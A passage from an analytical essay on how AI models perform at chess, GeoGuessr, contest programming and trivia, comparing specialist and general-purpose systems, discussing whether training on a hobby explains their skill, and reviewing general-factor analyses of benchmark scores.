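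A model's rating also depends heavily on the test. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated Lichess ratings too, from 32 games per model. It put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2,201, close to its rating on the public list, but GPT-5.6 Sol at 2,071, nearly 500 points above its rating there. A difference in scale can't easily explain that gap, since it should have affected both models. The prompts, the opponents and the small number of games may all have contributed.

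Good results on puzzles don't guarantee good play either. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 solved 96% of puzzles that required checkmate in one or two moves. But its rating is only 1,085 on the public list, which is based on whole games. Someone solving a puzzle knows that a strong move exists, while a player in a game has to notice this and also avoid mistakes in every other position.

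Specialist chess programs are still much stronger than general-purpose models. Stockfish has passed 3,700 on the scale used for chess programs, according to Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*. Another program, Leela Chess Zero, uses a neural network to judge positions. Even without searching through possible moves, that network rates 2,987 on Bhaskar and colleagues' scale, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro should score about one point in 100 games against the network alone.

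### The case for small models trained for one task

In his August 2026 essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Rosenblat argues that developers choose the largest general-purpose model too readily. Most of such a model's training goes into abilities that don't help it play chess. A smaller model costs less to run, and developers can train it for one task on ordinary hardware. If they run it themselves, they can also block illegal moves before the model makes them, which is hard to do with a chatbot that another company controls.

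*ChessArena* (2025), a chess test for language models, supports the point about illegal moves. A small Qwen model with extra chess training chose an illegal move 30.7% of the time when it had to work out the legal moves itself, but only 0.2% of the time when it received a list of them. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) report in *ChessArena* that this training brought the small model close to much larger reasoning models.

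Rosenblat's main examples fit his argument less well. Deep Blue and Stockfish are programs that search through enormous numbers of moves, not small language models with extra training. He also trained a tiny language model on a home computer, and it predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time, but that is weak evidence of how well it would play. By the time he wrote about language models cheating at chess, the best ones were making illegal moves in fewer than 1% of cases.

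How a small model is trained matters more than its size. C1-4B, the chess model from the paper with the puzzle results, lost all 32 of its games in Bhaskar and colleagues' tests. But *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained a Llama language model on chess and estimated its rating at 2,630, compared with about 1,750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The basic design of language models can support grandmaster-level play after enough training on chess, so it does not explain general-purpose models' weakness at the game.

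Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, a model that joins Leela's position-judging network to a small general-purpose language model so that it can play well and explain its moves. They first trained the connection between the two with questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check. The model then learned to write explanations from examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In each of seven further rounds, QUEEN analysed the positions that would follow its most promising moves, and another language model combined these analyses into an explanation of the original position. Stockfish's evaluations helped to filter out bad explanations, and QUEEN trained on the rest. Its rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, just below the 2,730 of a typical grandmaster in fast games on Lichess. QUEEN has about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading general-purpose models, but should score about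 95 points in 100 games against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

QUEEN used chess concepts less correctly in its explanations than the general-purpose models did. On a scale from 1 to 5, it scored 2.76, against 3.30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, so its own score is somewhat suspect, but Gemini's lead over QUEEN suggests that the weakness is real. The specialist training made QUEEN much better at choosing moves than at explaining them.

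### An early result from programming

In programming, a general-purpose model overtook a specialised one from the same developer within months. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), by OpenAI, compares o1, a version of o1 adapted for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, and early versions of o3. These models are now old, so the result doesn't show how current systems perform.

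The adapted version, o1-ioi, received extra training on programming and used a hand-designed strategy. For each part of a problem, it generated 10,000 programs. It ran them on random test inputs and grouped the programs that produced the same outputs, since correct programs should agree. It then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as human contestants.

| | Codeforces rating | Olympiad score, out of 600 |
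|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | – |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | – |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 396 |

o3 beat the gold-medal threshold of about 360 without the hand-made strategy. It had learned some of the same tricks in training. For example, it would write a slow but simple program and check its faster one against it. OpenAI concluded that more reinforcement learning could replace strategies designed by people.

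Specialisation helped, raising o1's rating by 541 points, but the change to o3 raised it by 1,051. Because o3 was a newer model with more training, the comparison does not separate the effect of being general from the effect of being a better model. Trying the hand-made strategy on o3 as well would have separated the two. The olympiad comparison was also not fully matched, because o1-ioi competed live while OpenAI tested o3 on the problems afterwards.

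Newer results suggest that specialised training helps weak models most. Ginsburg reports that, in single attempts at the 2025 olympiad's problems, specialised training more than doubled a small model's score but raised a much larger model's only from 45.5% to 50.7% of the available points. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that had none of this training, scored 66.0%. It is offered for general use, but its own developers may have trained it on similar problems.

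Developers also still use strategies for choosing among many programs, now often with general-purpose models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes one that brought gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model, to gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad. The OpenAI entry that beat every finalist at AtCoder in 2026 was also close to a general-purpose model, with a small harness.

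### What favours each side?

Chess suits specialist programs because its rules are fixed and a computer can apply them perfectly. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without learning from human games. It could play as many games as it needed and use the rules to determine who won each one. During play, a specialist program can also examine far more possibilities than a language model can write down. Kelly notes that Stockfish evaluates millions of positions a second, while GPT-5.6 Sol's written analyses in Bhaskar and colleagues' tests covered an average of about 24 moves per position.

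General-purpose models do better when each task is different and draws on varied knowledge. A contest programmer has to understand a new problem written in ordinary language and find a suitable method. A quizbowl player might be asked about Peruvian economics and then Japanese prints. A designer could build a separate system for each subject, but a model trained on a large part of the internet has already learned something about most of them.

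GeoGuessr falls in between. A computer can mark every guess, as it can a chess game, and Mao and colleagues suggest using their Street View software to train models as well as test them. But a model can't generate new places by playing against itself, so it can only learn from those that someone has photographed. To locate a photo, it may also need to read a sign or recognise a crop. PIGEON reached a high level with 100,000 locations, but general-purpose models could draw on much else that people have written and photographed.

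A specialised model can beat general-purpose models even when the subject matter is varied. BioCLIP outscored general-purpose models at naming birds, helped by a fixed list of species to choose from. Even without the formal rules of a game, a narrow set of possible answers and a large collection of labelled examples can give a specialised model some of the advantages it has in chess.

### The cost of an answer

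A specialist system usually costs more to build and less to use. Stockfish runs on a home computer, so an extra game costs almost nothing. On the public chess list, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort costs about 35 cents a game and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort almost $4. Bhaskar and colleagues often paid more than $15 a game for GPT-5.6 Sol. All these models play much worse than Stockfish, so paying for one makes sense only if the user wants something else, such as a conversation about the game.

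To build QUEEN, the researchers spent $652 on example explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol, enough to have about 43 games explained at $15 each or 1,850 at Gemini 4 Carbon's rate. The seven rounds of training added to the cost. A website with millions of chess players could recover these upfront costs quickly, but one player who wanted a few games explained could not.

A specialist geolocation system would save most users little money. Goedecke tested several models on 200 photographs for about $15 in total, or less than 8 cents a photograph. Someone with a few hundred pictures to locate would spend far more on collecting data and training a system like PIGEON. Rosenblat accepts that a general-purpose model is often the convenient choice, especially while a developer is still working out what the task requires.

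### Does borrowed skill count?

Any leading model could beat a grandmaster if it were connected to Stockfish and copied its moves. A user who only wants the best move has no reason to care which program found it. People also rely on tools, and engineers are not considered less skilled for using calculators.

However, a rating earned with Stockfish's help would be useless for measuring the depth of a model's own ability, because weak and strong models would both be playing Stockfish's moves and would get nearly the same rating. A person who used Stockfish in a tournament would be cheating, but if the rules allowed it, the grandmaster could consult it too, and the model's advantage would mostly disappear. Kaggle's ban on tools is therefore sensible for a test of chess skill.

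Using a tool well is still a separate skill. A model has to recognise that it needs help, describe the position correctly and interpret the reply. Geo-R1's invalid commands show that a model can have a lot of knowledge about a subject and still fail at this. Success would be evidence of skill with tools, so it should count towards the model's breadth as tool use, not as chess.

The case is different when the model writes the program itself. When o3 wrote a simple program to check its faster one, it did what a human contestant might do, and the result was its own. If a model wrote a strong chess program from scratch, the program's wins would be evidence that the model was good at programming, but not that it could play chess without the program.

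QUEEN is harder to classify because the borrowed network is part of the model. The 514 rating that Novaknown's headline gives for QUEEN without its chess engine comes from an early version that the researchers trained without the network, before the seven rounds of improvement. A version that had the network but skipped the questions about the board also rated 514. The language model therefore needed the network and also had to learn how to use it.

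QUEEN did not simply copy the network's choices either. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, it chose a different move from Leela's 53.8% of the time. Its chess skill belongs to the combined system, which is a specialist, rather than to the general-purpose language model alone.

Developers could connect a general-purpose model to specialist programs for dozens of board games. The model would appear to have much more breadth, but only in games for which somebody had already built a strong program. A count of the hobbies in which a model reaches champion level should therefore give separate totals with and without such programs.

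## Does the skill come from general ability or from training on the hobby?

A general-purpose model could be good at GeoGuessr because, like PIGEON, it was trained on the task. If so, its scores are weaker evidence of how it would do in a hobby it wasn't trained on. Most of the argument about this has concerned o3, which Scott Alexander tested in 2025 on pictures he expected to be nearly impossible to locate.

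### Alexander's photographs

Alexander took the first picture from Street View. The rest were his own old photographs, which were not online. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that he pasted screenshots into a drawing program to remove hidden location data, and flipped them left to right to make them harder to match with Street View. He used Kelsey Piper's long prompt.

| Picture | True location | o3's first guess |
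|---|---|---|
| A featureless plain | Near Amistad, by the Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, about 110 miles away |
| Rocks and a home-made flag | Kala Pattar, north of Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep |
| A student's room | Rohnert Park, California | Ohio State University |
| A close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
| Brown river water | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges near Varanasi |
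| A suburban house | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The guess for the plain would have earned about 4,440 of GeoGuessr's 5,000 points. The flag belonged to a country that Alexander and about a dozen others had made up, so it could not have helped o3 identify Nepal.

Some of the misses were also partly right. o3 dated the picture of the student's room to between 2000 and 2007, and Alexander had taken it in about 2005. It ranked the Mekong fourth for the brown water, on the assumption that dams had recently made the river clearer. When Alexander told it the picture was from 2008, it put the Mekong first but chose a stretch near Phnom Penh, far downstream of the correct location. The suburban house should have been easier than the plain, yet o3 placed it in the wrong state.

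### The tourist pattern

Alexander's readers then tried their own photographs, and he collected the results in a second Astral Codex Ten post. The most thorough tester gave o3 ten pictures. It named the exact resort in Costa Rica and the right state park in Maryland, came within a kilometre in Jerusalem, and mistook one old Detroit car factory for another 3 km away. But it placed a picture of central Illinois in Japan, 10,500 km away, and one of Buffalo, New York, in Wales. Its median error was about 255 km.

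The tester concluded that o3 did best at tourist destinations, where people take a lot of pictures. Other readers' results mostly supported this. One tried streets in Siberia, where o3 recognised Russia if it saw a flag or Russian writing but otherwise sometimes got the country wrong. Even when it got the country right, its guess was usually thousands of kilometres off. Another reader tried a mountain scene in Kyrgyzstan. o3 guessed Colorado, and when given a second chance, it still didn't suggest anywhere in Central Asia.

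The pattern also fits Alexander's pictures, since the Nepal photograph came from a popular trekking route and the house from an ordinary suburb. One reader objected that anyone might guess Everest from a picture of a flag among Himalayan rocks. Alexander responded by testing o3 on more vague pictures of mountains. It recognised the upper slopes of Mount Fuji but mistook a path on Mount Olympus for a trail in the American Midwest.

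One exception among the ten pictures was a Six Flags amusement park in New Jersey, which o3 placed in Southern California. Famous places may also be easier to locate because they look unusual, not only because the model has seen more pictures of them. The readers' tests can't separate these explanations.

### Did OpenAI train o3 on GeoGuessr?

Daniel Kang, one of the people who commented on Alexander's tests, thought that they should not change anyone's view of AI very much. His argument has five steps:

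1. OpenAI trained o3 by reinforcement learning on an enormous number of tasks, including many whose answers a program can check.
2. Locating a photograph is a task of this kind.
3. OpenAI therefore probably trained o3 on it.
4. Systems with enough training data for one task have been beating human experts since AlphaGo in 2016, and a specialist system had already beaten a GeoGuessr professional.
5. So o3's skill at GeoGuessr is more of the same, and says little about how general its abilities are.

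The first two steps are sound. The third is a reasonable guess about what OpenAI would have found worthwhile. A commenter on the original Astral Codex Ten post offered some indirect support for it. When people gave o3 a landscape with a road and no question, it tried to locate the scene about a third of the time, and its reasoning often included the word "GeoGuessr". But the same behaviour could come from training on ordinary web pages, where captions often state where a picture was taken.

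Kang goes further and predicts that o3 should reach expert level on every task that is easy to check. Chess is a counterexample, because its results are easy to check, yet o3 plays only at the level of an ordinary amateur. Either OpenAI did not train o3 much on chess or the training did not make it an expert. Either way, the fact that a task is easy to check is not enough to predict a model's skill at it.

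Alexander found Kang's argument plausible but replied with results from DeepGuessr, a geolocation test that people can also play. o1 came first, with Gemini and o3 close behind, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did almost as well. The last two are not reasoning models, and Alexander expected them to have had less training after the initial stage, probably too little to include GeoGuessr. If they did nearly as well without it, special training can't explain most of o3's skill.

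Later evidence makes this reply less convincing. In tests by Talreja and colleagues, GPT-5 named the wrong country about half as often as GPT-4.1, though the two models differ in more than their reasoning training. Newer models are also not always better at geolocation. When the investigative journalism group Bellingcat repeated its tests in *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, GPT-5 did worse than the older o4-mini-high.

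Alan Ritter, who worked on GeoRC with James Hays, told Georgia Tech that when OpenAI released GPT-4 Vision, the company said the model could do little more than recognise a city or a famous monument. The researchers found that it was excellent at geolocation. If OpenAI believed what it said, it had not deliberately trained the model for this. But the company was also answering concerns about privacy, which gave it a reason to play down the ability.

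Neither side can settle the dispute while the training data stay secret. Kang can't identify a GeoGuessr task that OpenAI used, and Alexander can't show that GPT-4o was never trained on one. Hays describes models as untrained for geolocation, but he can only be sure that his own group didn't train them for it. OpenAI could resolve the dispute by listing the tasks it used, or by letting outsiders test the version of o3 from before reinforcement learning.

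### Four possible sources of skill

Kang contrasts special training with general ability, but a model might become good at a hobby in at least four ways. Each should produce a different pattern of results, which outsiders can look for without seeing the training data.

| Source | What to expect if it explains the skill |
|---|---|
| Memorised test items | Scores fall sharply on pictures or questions newer than the training data |
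| Dense coverage in ordinary training data | New items cause no trouble, but accuracy is lower for places and facts that appear rarely |
| Deliberate practice on the hobby | Scores jump after reinforcement learning on the task, and much less on tasks the model did not practise |
| Transfer from other tasks | Scores rise after training on something else, and the model can also play newly invented games |

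A model's skill can come from both general ability and training on the hobby. For example, it might learn about Malaysian electricity poles from ordinary web pages, and learn from practice how to use that knowledge to guess where a photo was taken.

### Have models memorised the answers?

Memorised items explain little of the models' skill at geolocation. The Nepal photograph had never been online, and models ranked almost the same in GeoGuesser Bench on locations that did not come from a public championship. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran two further checks in *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*.

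One test used Street View pictures of ten locations in each of three US cities, taken in three different years. Models named the right city for 79.2% of the pictures from 2014, 84.6% from 2019 and 82.5% from 2024. The 2024 pictures were newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so those models could not have seen them in training. Accuracy was lowest on the oldest pictures, even though they had been available for longest. But there were only 30 pictures from each year, so the differences could be chance. A model may also recognise a street from earlier pictures of the same buildings.

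For a second check, the researchers used unpublished photographs they had taken themselves in six cities. GPT-4o named the right city for 88% of these on average, against 69% for Street View pictures of the same cities. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 77% on the photographs and 69% on Street View. The photographs tended to show more of the scene, so they may have been easier, but models relying on memorised answers would have done better on Street View.

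Anthropic checked for memorisation in a different way on a test that asked models to work out where Twitter users lived from a week of their posts. The data had been public since 2010. The researchers gave each model the pseudonyms of 185 users without any of their posts, so that it could succeed only by remembering the answers. No model did better than someone who always guessed New York City. This is good evidence that the models had not learned a list of users and locations, but weaker evidence that they had never memorised the posts, since reading a post might help a model recall something that a pseudonym would not.

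The result is similar for trivia. Qwen2.5's accuracy on *Jeopardy!* clues fell by only two percentage points when the clues were newer than its training data.

### Rare places and rare facts

New pictures of familiar places therefore cause little trouble, which makes coverage a more promising explanation. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o pictures from the ten largest cities in each of several countries. It named the right city 57% of the time in the United States but only 22% in Nigeria. Lagos accounted for a tenth of the Nigerian pictures, but GPT-4o answered Lagos for 44% of them and never answered Nnewi or Uyo.

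Other tests show the same tendency. In *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), a study of South Korea, when the models guessed wrong, they usually erred towards Seoul. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) reports better results in North America and Western Europe than in regions with less data.

Guessing the biggest city can be sensible when the clues are poor. If a picture comes from somewhere in Nigeria, for example, Lagos is a good guess because so many people live and take photographs there. Huang and colleagues used equal numbers of pictures from each city, which penalised this strategy, but a model that could tell the cities apart would not need it.

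Facts are easier to study than photographs because researchers can count how often a fact appears in a collection of text. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) counted how often facts appeared in the text that several models had all learned from. Most of the models did about equally well on common facts and differed mainly on rare ones.

The broadest measurement comes from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly works on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the works existed, whether the details were right and whether they were relevant. For the 16 models with a simple design and a known size, this formula fitted the scores best:

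quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀P + 0.46 · log₁₀S − 5.19)

where P is the model's size in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns in training), S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) keeps the result between 0 and 1. S stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data, which the researchers could not see. The table shows what the formula gives in four cases.

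| Size of model | Topic with 1,000,000 works | Topic with 100 works |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.40 |

Having ten times as many works on a topic adds 0.46 inside the brackets, about as much as doubling the size of the model. So a larger model can make up for thin coverage, but it may need to be much larger. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the dropout topic.

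The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in scores, and the study is correlational, so some other difference between well-known and obscure topics may contribute. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked what models learned and forgot during training, also found that frequency alone doesn't determine whether a model retains a fact. Still, the same pattern appears in hobbies. GPT-5.2 was best at identifying animals that had hundreds or thousands of photographs on iNaturalist, and GPT-4o missed far more quiz questions when the answer had no Wikipedia entry.

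A model that can't recall a rare fact may still be able to use it if given it. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system that searches the training data for a relevant document and shows it to the model before the model answers. This helped considerably with questions on rarely covered subjects, so the model often had trouble remembering the fact rather than understanding it.

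One result goes against the pattern. *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (2026) tested Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, on tourist attractions that varied widely in popularity, measured by views of their Wikipedia pages. Sora 2 depicted obscure attractions almost as accurately as famous ones. But even an obscure attraction has visitors who photograph it, unlike a side street in Siberia. Wikipedia views may also be a poor guide to how many pictures of a place were in the training data.

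### A model before and after practice

The most direct way to measure the effect of practice is to test a model before and after training it on GeoGuessr. *How to turn a game into an RL environment the technical intuition* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, did this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small vision-language model. The main training run took about ten hours and cost about $100, which confirms Kang's second step, that geolocation is easy to turn into a training task.

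The model could turn the camera, zoom, walk along the road and try out pins on a map before it committed to a guess. Its reward for a guess d kilometres from the true location was

reward = (½e^(−d/1,493) + ½e^(−d/5,000)) × (1 − cost)

where the cost rose with each look, step or pin, up to a maximum of 0.2. The second exponential matters for a weak player. Under an earlier version of the rule, 77 of 200 practice rounds earned exactly zero, and a guess 3,300 km off earned no more than one 18,700 km off. A model can't learn to prefer the nearer guess from a reward that treats them the same.

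Hugging Face tested the model on 200 other locations in 73 countries, all at least a kilometre from any training location.

| | Before training | After 200 locations | After 1,000 locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.483 | 0.639 | 0.645 |
| Median error, km | 1,226 | 675 | 662 |
| Turns per round | 6.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Guesses thousands of km off, % | 29.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

Training nearly halved the small model's median error. It overtook GPT-5.4-mini and every other Qwen3.5 model in the test, including one about a hundred times its size, but not Claude Sonnet 5. It can't have memorised the test locations, because none of them was in the training set.

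The speed of the improvement suggests that the model mostly learned to use the geography it already knew, rather than learning much more. It made about 97% of its gain on the first 200 locations, fewer than three for each country in the test, which is too few to learn what the world's roads look like. It stopped looking around, recognised the region at a glance and named a likely city, repeatedly giving the coordinates of central Rome for scenes in Italy. Some of the gain was unrelated to geography. Before training, the model had invented the results of its own actions in 32 of the 200 rounds, and Hugging Face attributes a good part of the improvement to fixing this.

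If o3's development was similar, both sides of the argument are partly right. OpenAI may well have trained o3 on geolocation and raised its score a lot, while most of the knowledge behind its guesses came from ordinary web pages. Comparing scores before and after training can't show how much of the final skill came from the training, because a model with no knowledge of places would have gained little from it. Results from one small model may not apply to o3. Specialised training gave large models much smaller gains in programming contests, probably because they had fewer weaknesses to correct.

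### Does training on one task help with another?

Transfer between tasks matters most for Kang's conclusion, because it would let a model do well at a hobby that nobody had trained it for. Researchers have measured transfer by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on others.

Training on one task helps most with other tasks that resemble it. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model in six social settings, two of which involved haggling over a price. Training on the first haggling task raised the model's score on the second from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on the second raised its score on the first from 0.318 to 0.502. The model trained on the second task scored 0.838 on that task but was, on average, no better than before at the other five.

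Transfer also depends on what the model already knows. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other subjects, but much less at logic puzzles and simulation, which are rarer in ordinary training data. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on logic problems brought a model to about 97% on a logic test, while training on mathematics or science left it at roughly 30%. Both papers suggest that a model needs direct training on subjects that are rare in its ordinary training data.

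Champions' hobbies are also hard, and transfer seems to weaken as tasks get harder. In the 2025 study, the benefit to mathematics and code was much smaller on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and on LiveCodeBench, which uses programming contest problems. This is some evidence that transfer alone does not explain championship-level results.

Training on games can improve a model's performance in other subjects. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained a small Qwen model on text-based games. The model soon stopped improving at the games, but its results rose by 21.8% in algebra and 13.1% on a set of cognitive puzzles. The researchers think it had learned to handle several constraints at once.

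A model may learn from algebra to check its work or weigh several clues together, but it can't learn from algebra which countries use black caps on their roadside bollards. In hobbies that depend on facts, transfer can improve a player's judgement but not supply the facts. Transfer can help more in contest programming and chess, because the rules and the problem statement contain most of what a player strictly needs.

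A newly invented game would be the best test of transfer, since nobody could have practised it or written a guide to it. Contest programming comes fairly close. Organisers write new problems for each contest, so OpenAI's system can't have won the 2026 finals by remembering the solutions. But the problems resembled thousands of earlier ones, and developers train their models heavily on code. Changing the rules of a familiar game would be a stricter test. For example, a model and a human with the same rating in ordinary chess could each play games with the knights and bishops swapped at the start. If the model's play suffered far more, that would suggest that it relied more on familiar positions.

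### Is human skill any different?

Strong human players also practise. Patterson uses flashcards, and Casapu writes out his reasons. Nobody discounts Casapu's title because he prepared for it, so training alone is no reason to discount a model's score as a measure of its skill at GeoGuessr.

Kang's objection about what the score implies for other abilities also applies to people. A GeoGuessr title is weak evidence that its holder can program. However, it is usually clear what a person has practised, and employers or rivals can ask, whereas only the developer knows what a model was trained on.

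Models don't necessarily practice much more than people do. Qwen3.5-4B played 8,000 rounds, which would take a person about 133 hours at a minute each. Before that, it had learned from far more text and pictures than anyone could look at in a lifetime, yet it was still much worse than a champion. A player can learn an unusual bollard from one flashcard and a few reviews, whereas models tend to miss facts that appear only rarely in their training data. People therefore seem to learn more from each example.

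Human practice also carries over to some extent. Trevor Rainbolt, whose methods rely heavily on roads and on Street View's cars, has identified where pictures that show neither were taken, including one that is almost entirely blue. But Alexander could not tell how many other attempts had failed besides the successful clips, and Rainbolt attributed one of the successful guesses to luck.

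## What can results across many hobbies say about breadth and depth?

In 2026, an OpenAI system beat every finalist at a programming championship. Claude Opus 4.8 came within 9% of the finalists' score at GeoGuessr and got 96% of a sample of *Jeopardy!* clues right. It would be hard to name a person who is that good at all three. Some people see this as a sign of a new kind of general ability. Their argument runs as follows:

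1. One model rivals top hobbyists in several pursuits.
2. Those pursuits have little to do with one another.
3. No person is that good at so many unrelated things.
4. So the model has a general ability that people lack.

### One model or several?

The three results come from two developers' systems, and the programming entry had a harness and extra computing. Combining the best AI result in each field creates a composite competitor, which should be compared with a composite human who plays GeoGuessr like Casapu and chess like a grandmaster. That human would still beat general-purpose models at chess and speedrunning, and probably at GeoGuessr.

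A single leading model would probably do well in all three fields, since models that lead on one test tend to lead on others. But the argument depends on results for one model across many hobbies, under the same harness and budget, and few such results exist.

The hobbies also overlap more than they seem to. GeoGuessr and trivia both reward knowing an enormous number of facts, which a model can learn from the same web pages. Contest programming depends much less on recalling facts.

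### Picking the best of fifty hobbies

People hear about the hobbies in which AI does surprisingly well. Suppose a model's level varies from hobby to hobby along a bell curve, and someone tries it at 50 of them. The best result then has an even chance of being more than about 2.2 standard deviations above the model's average. If F is the chance that one result falls below some level, the chance that all 50 do is F^50. This equals one half when F is 98.6%, which corresponds to a level about 2.2 standard deviations above average.

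Suppose a model's average level across hobbies is that of the median regular player, and its level varies between hobbies as much as regular players vary within one. In its best hobby, it would typically beat 98.6% of players. If its level varied one and a half times as much, that figure would rise to 99.95%. So a more uneven model will have more impressive best results, even if its typical level is the same.

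The best result rises slowly as the number of hobbies grows, typically from 1.5 standard deviations above average with 10 hobbies to 2.7 with 200.

A famous win in a long enough match shows that the model really is that good at that hobby, but not that it is nearly as good at the next one. If the match was short, the win probably also overstates the model's skill at that hobby, because the best of many results is partly due to luck. If luck accounts for half of the variance in the results, a result 2.2 standard deviations above average should fall to about 1.1 when someone repeats the match.

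Selection also favours the human side. A champion is the best of perhaps millions of players at one game, whereas only a few dozen leading models exist. A model that comes close to a champion is impressive even if someone picked the hobby to make the model look good.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which the top models do badly also tend to get noticed. If so, published results include too many very good and very bad performances and too few middling ones. Drawing hobbies at random from a list made in advance, then publishing every result, would give a better estimate of a model's typical level.

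### How rare is a person with two such skills?

If skills were independent, a person in the top 0.1% at one pursuit would have only a 0.1% chance of being in the top 0.1% at another. One person in a million, or about 8,000 in a world of 8 billion, would reach that level in two pursuits, and one in a billion, or eight people, would reach it in three. By this calculation, a model at that level in three unrelated fields looks almost superhuman in its breadth.

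But skills are not independent. For example, a good memory helps with both geography and trivia. The table assumes that each skill follows a bell curve, and shows how many people would be in the top 0.1% at two skills at once for different correlations between them.

| Correlation between the skills | People per million in the top 0.1% at both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 54 |
| 0.7 | 160 |
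| 1 | 1,000 |

Even a moderate correlation of 0.5 between two skills makes people in the top 0.1% at both more than 50 times as common as they would be if the skills were uncorrelated. Such people are still rare, since only about 5% of those in the top 0.1% at one skill would also be in the top 0.1% at the other.

Limited practice time has the opposite effect. Suppose it takes 5,000 hours to reach the top 0.1% at a pursuit, and a keen amateur has 1,000 hours a year. Reaching that level would take five years for one pursuit, twenty for four and 250 for fifty, even if no skill ever faded. Practising Street View also leaves less time for chess, so serious players of one game may be worse at others than their talent would allow.

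Limited lifespan, as well as limited ability, therefore helps explain why so few people are champions at several things. Nobody knows how many fields Casapu could master with 250 years to practise. A model doesn't face the same time limit, because its training can cover many hobbies at once. This advantage makes one model useful for many things, but it doesn't show that the model would pick up a new hobby faster than a person would.

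### Is there a general factor?

Correlations between scores on different tests give better evidence about generality. Psychologists have studied these correlations in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, g, contributed to performance on all of them. AI researchers now apply the same methods to models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

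The simplest method, principal-component analysis, is easiest to follow with two benchmarks. Researchers rescale the scores on each so that the average is 0 and the variance, a measure of spread, is 1. If the correlation between the benchmarks is r, then

variance of (score 1 + score 2)/√2 = 1 + r

variance of (score 1 − score 2)/√2 = 1 − r

When r is 0.8, the sum accounts for 1.8 of the total variance of 2, or 90%. Knowing each model's sum is then nearly as good as knowing both of its scores. The sum is the first principal component. With k benchmarks that all have the same correlation r with one another, it accounts for a share of

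(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Factor analysis is a related method that first sets aside the part of each score that is peculiar to one test, including luck.

Several groups, including Epoch AI, have done this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed scores on ten popular benchmarks, and *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covered tests of AI agents. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared the results for models with those for people. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks.

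| | Models and benchmarks | Variance in the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 8 models, 54 benchmarks | 73.7% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 7 models, 10 benchmarks | 86.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90.0% |

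Every analysis found one dominant dimension, but the percentages aren't directly comparable because small datasets make a general factor look stronger. With five unrelated benchmarks, the first component would still account for at least 20% of the variance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had scores for fewer than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so they had to use small subsets with no gaps.

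For people, according to Krakauer, the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance. With ten equally correlated tests, that corresponds to correlations of about 0.33 to 0.56, close to the 0.3 and 0.5 rows in the table of double talents. Models therefore seem to have a stronger general factor than people, which at first sight supports the argument for an unusually general ability.

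### One number for each model

The best-known attempt to put this factor to use is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each model gets one capability number, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which sets how quickly scores on it rise with capability. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

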